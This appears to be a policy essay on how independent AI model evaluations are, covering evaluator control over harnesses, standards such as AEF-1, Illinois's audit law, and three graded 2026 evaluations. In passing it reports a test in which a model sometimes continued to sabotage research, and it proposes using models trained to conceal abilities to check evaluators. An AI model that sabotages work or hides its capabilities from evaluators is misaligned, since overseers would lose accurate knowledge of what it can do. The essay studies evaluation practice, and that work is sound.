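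Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partially independent. This is partly true by definition, because the ability to run and repeat tests is one of the framework's three conditions. Only two projects reached the highest grade. One of them, a South African study of sentiment analysis, used university hardware and rented cloud computers with no outside funding, so independence doesn't have to be expensive. None of the twelve projects documented having access to an unreleased version of a company's model. Independence is easiest to achieve after a launch, when the findings can no longer affect the decision to release.

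The third condition matters less for a single report than for a series. An evaluator that never expects to test the lab again has no future access to lose, so it may be more willing to publish bad news. But without continued access, nobody can tell whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an evaluator writes its own questions, runs its own harness and scores the results, but the lab decides whether anyone else can read them. The evaluation fails the first condition, even if its measurements are excellent. The lab can rely on the results because it sees them all. Other readers see only what the lab allowed, so they should trust a favourable finding less than an unfavourable one, which the lab had a reason to block.

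A second evaluator uses the lab's harness but can edit it, replace it, keep a copy and publish whatever it finds. It is more independent than the first evaluator, although it wrote less of the software. Using the lab's harness is a methodological choice, and may be a poor one for comparing models from several labs. The evaluator also needs enough time to make changes. With two days and a large body of unfamiliar code, it will probably run the harness unchanged. A report should therefore state both what the evaluator was allowed to change and what it did change.

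The third case is a government institute that tests unreleased models through voluntary agreements. Its staff are publicly funded, so it can work for years without having to please customers. But it can't repeat a test if the lab ends its access, and the UK institute had no testing period before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1. Under Adan and colleagues' rules, such an institute has partial infrastructure authority at best. Their definition covers influence from labs and suppliers but omits the pressure a government institute may face from ministers who want to attract AI investment or avoid a dispute with an ally.

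A legal right of access would remove much of the weakness in the third case, because an evaluator with that right would not need the lab's goodwill to run a test again. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules specify that this access includes the weights, the infrastructure hosting the model, and every level of access the lab gives its own employees.

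Close access alone doesn't make an evaluation independent. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreements over publication have already put the independence of this work in doubt. An embedded evaluator may learn far more than one working through an API but have less freedom to discuss what it learns.

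### What the standards ask for

AEF-1 is the standard that deals most directly with independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published it in 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and revise their tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. Under AEF-1, people should not take part if they or their immediate family own shares in the company. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the standard also deals with payments that depend on the outcome.

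AEF-1 is useful to a reader because it is applied to one particular evaluation, but its conditions are hard to meet. Adan and colleagues could compare eight African evaluations with it, and none documented every condition for the African participants. They doubt that many academic evaluations anywhere would.

Labs that sign the European Union's code of practice must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research. The code describes 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels to match the code's requirements. Labs must also document external evaluations in the reports they prepare under the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

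The code also affects how good the harness must be, because it requires model evaluations to meet the state of the art. The Future Society, a nonprofit, argues that what counts as state of the art should depend on wider expert validation, such as independent reproduction, and not just on acceptance by the labs. On that reading, a lab could break its commitments by using a scaffold that outsiders had shown to be weak.

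Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 matches the best current practice and is their recommended baseline. At Level 2, which they want the leading labs to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the lab's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the lab.

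These levels measure assurance, which is related to independence but distinct from it. An independent evaluator with only API access may provide very little assurance, while an auditor with deep access could still be too close to the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore add separate safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between labs and auditors. They also want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria, and they want an audit's conclusions to expire when an important assumption stops being true. For example, a new scaffold could make last month's capability result out of date.

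The two newest documents give less guidance on who should control a test. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), the renamed network of government institutes, published good practice for automated tests. It excluded agent evaluations, and therefore most decisions about scaffolds. In August the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations that suit their own purposes. The public comment period ended on October 6.

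| Standard | Legal force | Bearing on control of the harness |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary, though a contract could make it binding | Direct: the evaluator controls the methods |
| EU code of practice | Labs choose whether to sign; it supports binding duties in the AI Act | Partial: it covers access, time and the quality of evaluations |
| AI Assurance Levels | Voluntary | Partial: auditors define metrics and criteria |
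| International network's guidance | Voluntary | Slight: it leaves out agent evaluations |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Voluntary draft | Slight: it helps organisations design a test |

None of these gives outside evaluators a general legal right to use their own harness. AEF-1 comes closest, but a lab can ignore it. The AI Act binds labs, and Dave and colleagues note that it requires them to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. But that duty doesn't give every outside evaluator a right to test those models.

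Binding requirements for outside testing are uncommon elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 relevant provisions provided for self-assessment and only 30 for assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. The third-party requirements were mostly in financial supervision and data protection, not in rules written for AI.

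### What Illinois requires, and what it leaves out

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to make the largest AI developers hire independent auditors every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that the existing frontier AI laws in California and New York did not require such an audit. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement a year later.

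The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, including the audit, fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company could train an equally capable model without needing an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that a company that crosses the threshold later will have 90 days before the duty applies.

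In Cooley's account, the auditor has four tasks:

- to evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the law
- to assess its internal controls and governance
- to identify any material departures from the legal requirements
- to recommend improvements where appropriate

None of these tasks requires the auditor to run the model. An auditor might repeat a few tests to check the lab's records, but the audit is mainly about whether the lab did what the law and its own published safety framework required. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls an outside check on a lab's own assessments "confirmation" and distinguishes it from work in which outsiders apply independent methods.

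Suppose a lab's framework promises to test each model's hacking ability with 5 million tokens per attempt, and an auditor confirms that the lab did this and recorded the results honestly. The audit would be correct, but the test could still miss abilities that appear only with a larger token budget, as some did in AISI's hacking tests. To find that problem, someone would have to question the budget or rerun the test with a larger one.

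The framework must also provide for third-party evaluators, and the lab must disclose their involvement when it releases a model. The law covers both auditing and testing, but it sets a yearly schedule only for the audit. A reader who sees that a lab passed its Illinois audit should still look for a separate outside evaluation of the model.

The developer hires the auditor, but the law requires the auditor to have suitable expertise, avoid specified conflicts of interest, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Following those standards will be difficult at first because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, nobody has yet set up criteria or institutions to certify AI evaluators. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. By the same deadline, it must give the report itself to the state's emergency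 management agency and attorney general, who can then check some of what the public can't see.

Three other states passed related laws in 2026, and members of Congress have proposed stronger ones. Kalkar and colleagues reviewed the measures up to October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect on outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, April 2026 | Orders a study of independent verification |
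| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Lets the state approve verification organisations, but no lab has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence |
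| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Would set up audits twice a year by federally licensed organisations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 | Would require assessments every six months by federally licensed organisations |

California's approach may improve the supply of qualified assessors without creating much demand for them. In Connecticut, a company that passes an assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. That could encourage more companies to take part, but it also gives them a reason to look for a lenient assessor. Of the laws in the table, only Illinois's requires labs to undergo an outside assessment.

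### Three evaluations graded

Readers can judge an evaluation's independence in more detail than the word "independent" conveys by asking who could change the result at each of the seven decisions behind it. The table does this for three evaluations from the summer of 2026: METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, AVERI's double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5, as Anthropic reported them in its system card.

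| Decision | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | AVERI on Gemini | AISI on Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and scope | Shared: METR ran its usual assessment with OpenAI's permission | Shared: Google agreed to take part and AVERI took no payment | Shared: a public body tested with Anthropic's permission |
| Model | Lab: OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards | Lab: Google supplied the weights | Lab: Anthropic supplied the model |
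| Questions | Evaluator: METR's standard software tasks | Evaluator: unused prompts from MLCommons | Evaluator: AISI's own hacking and sabotage tests |
| Harness | Evaluator: METR's scaffold, with OpenAI's Codex guide as an option | Shared: Google kept part of its code hidden | Evaluator: AISI's own test environment |
| Budget and time | Shared: METR ran the attempts through OpenAI's API | Shared: AVERI had a fixed set of prompts and Google ran the cloud service | AISI allowed 100 million tokens per hacking attempt; the system card doesn't state the testing window |
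| Scoring | Evaluator: METR, with access to raw reasoning | Evaluator: AVERI's staff | Evaluator: AISI |
| Publication | Lab approval: OpenAI had to approve the post | No public score; Google received a confidential report | Lab: Anthropic published the results in its system card |

In each case the lab supplied the model and the evaluator controlled the questions and scoring. The cases differ more in the harness and publication rows. METR had more control over its harness than AVERI did, but AVERI's questions were better protected. Because AVERI's test gives the public no score, its strong controls are evidence to an outside reader that the method works, but not that Gemini is safe.

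METR's evaluation doesn't fit neatly on the scale that Adan and colleagues used for their African cases. Their "partial" grade is for evaluators who control design and publication but depend on infrastructure that a supplier can withdraw. METR controlled the design and could run the tests, but it needed approval to publish. The next grade down, "minimal", is for people who contribute content but can't run the evaluation, which is too low for METR. Calling the testing largely independent and the publication dependent is more informative than giving both a single label.

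A reader also has to check which evidence supports the main conclusion. The questions, harness and scoring in the table were METR's, but METR based its judgement that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

Believing AISI's hacking result requires little trust in Anthropic as its publisher, because the lab had little reason to exaggerate how well Opus 5 attacked the simulated network. The sabotage result, in which the model rarely continued to compromise research, is more reassuring and so needs closer checking. Readers would want to know whether the tested checkpoint matched the released model and whether Anthropic could have withheld a worse result. They can't learn the second from a summary in a lab's system card, because the summary would look the same either way.

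The system card doesn't give the length of AISI's testing window, but that isn't evidence that the window was short. Adan and colleagues likewise treat an undocumented role as unreported rather than absent. Evaluators who don't say whether the lab had control also shouldn't get more credit than those who disclose that it did. METR got a weak mark for publication because it disclosed the approval clause. If leaving out such details earned a better mark, evaluators would have a reason to disclose less.

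Better reporting would fill many of the gaps. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing enough for others to assess an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. AISI notes that the Canadian proposal lets evaluators withhold dangerous details, such as data on chemical weapons or methods for getting past safeguards. That exception would not justify leaving out the testing dates or the lab's power over the report.

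### When a dependent test is the better one

A checklist can reward the wrong things. A lab might grant every right in the contract but allow too little time to use them. An evaluator might have complete freedom but a poor harness. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation could become a commodity, with simple checklists replacing scientific care. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn against audits becoming a "checkbox exercise".

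The second problem can be serious. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks with good support, and its lab has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 50%. The lab's own staff measure 56%, while an independent team with a weak scaffold measures 35%. The lab's figure is four percentage points too low, and the independent figure is 25 points too low. Anyone who always trusted the more independent source would wrongly conclude that the stronger safeguards were unnecessary.

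Independence still matters, but the reader has to consider which result the lab would have preferred. Here the lab's 56% is believable despite coming from the lab, because it obliges the lab to spend money on safeguards. If the lab had measured 35% and the outsider 60%, the outsider's figure would deserve more weight, provided the transcripts showed real successes and not cheating. In either case, the higher score is better evidence of what the model can do.

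On a public coding benchmark, by contrast, the lab wants a high score, so a high score from the lab needs independent confirmation, while a low one is easier to believe. A lab can have both interests in the same test if it uses its hacking score to sell a security product and also to decide whether the product is safe.

| | Skilled test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Result against the lab's interest | Credible even from the lab | May reflect the weak test, except that a real success at a dangerous task still counts |
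| Result in the lab's interest | Credible if the evaluator was independent | Little support for the lab's claim, whoever ran it |

A reassuring result about a dangerous ability is credible only if the evaluator was both independent and skilled. Averaging the two makes no sense, because a perfect score for independence can't make up for a harness that cut off half the instructions.

An evaluator's skill is harder to see than its contractual freedom, but other fields have ways to check it. Kalkar and colleagues note that American drug regulators ask for data showing that a laboratory method suits its purpose, and that nuclear regulators compare a computer model's predictions with experiments. They also distinguish evidence that an evaluator can apply a method properly from evidence that the method supports the claim. For example, a team could run a multiple-choice biology test flawlessly and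 still learn little about whether a model would help someone with laboratory work.

As a basic check, an evaluator can first run an AI harness on a public model that other skilled teams have already tested. If the model scores far lower than it did with their harnesses, the evaluator should look for faults in the new one before drawing any conclusion about an unreleased model. This check isn't sufficient, because a harness that suits one model may not suit the next. Claude Opus 4.1 scored at least as high with Princeton's scaffold as with Claude Code, so the scaffold would have passed, but Opus 4.5 then scored far lower with it than with Claude Code. The evaluator therefore also needs to read failed runs on the new model and try a second harness.

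Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing another idea from forensic laboratories, where examiners can receive test cases mixed in with their normal work without knowing which they are. An AI version might give evaluators a model that a third party had trained to hide a particular ability. If an evaluator regularly found the ability, its reports of finding nothing in real models would deserve some trust. An evaluator that regularly missed it would still be independent, but its reports of finding nothing would provide little reassurance.
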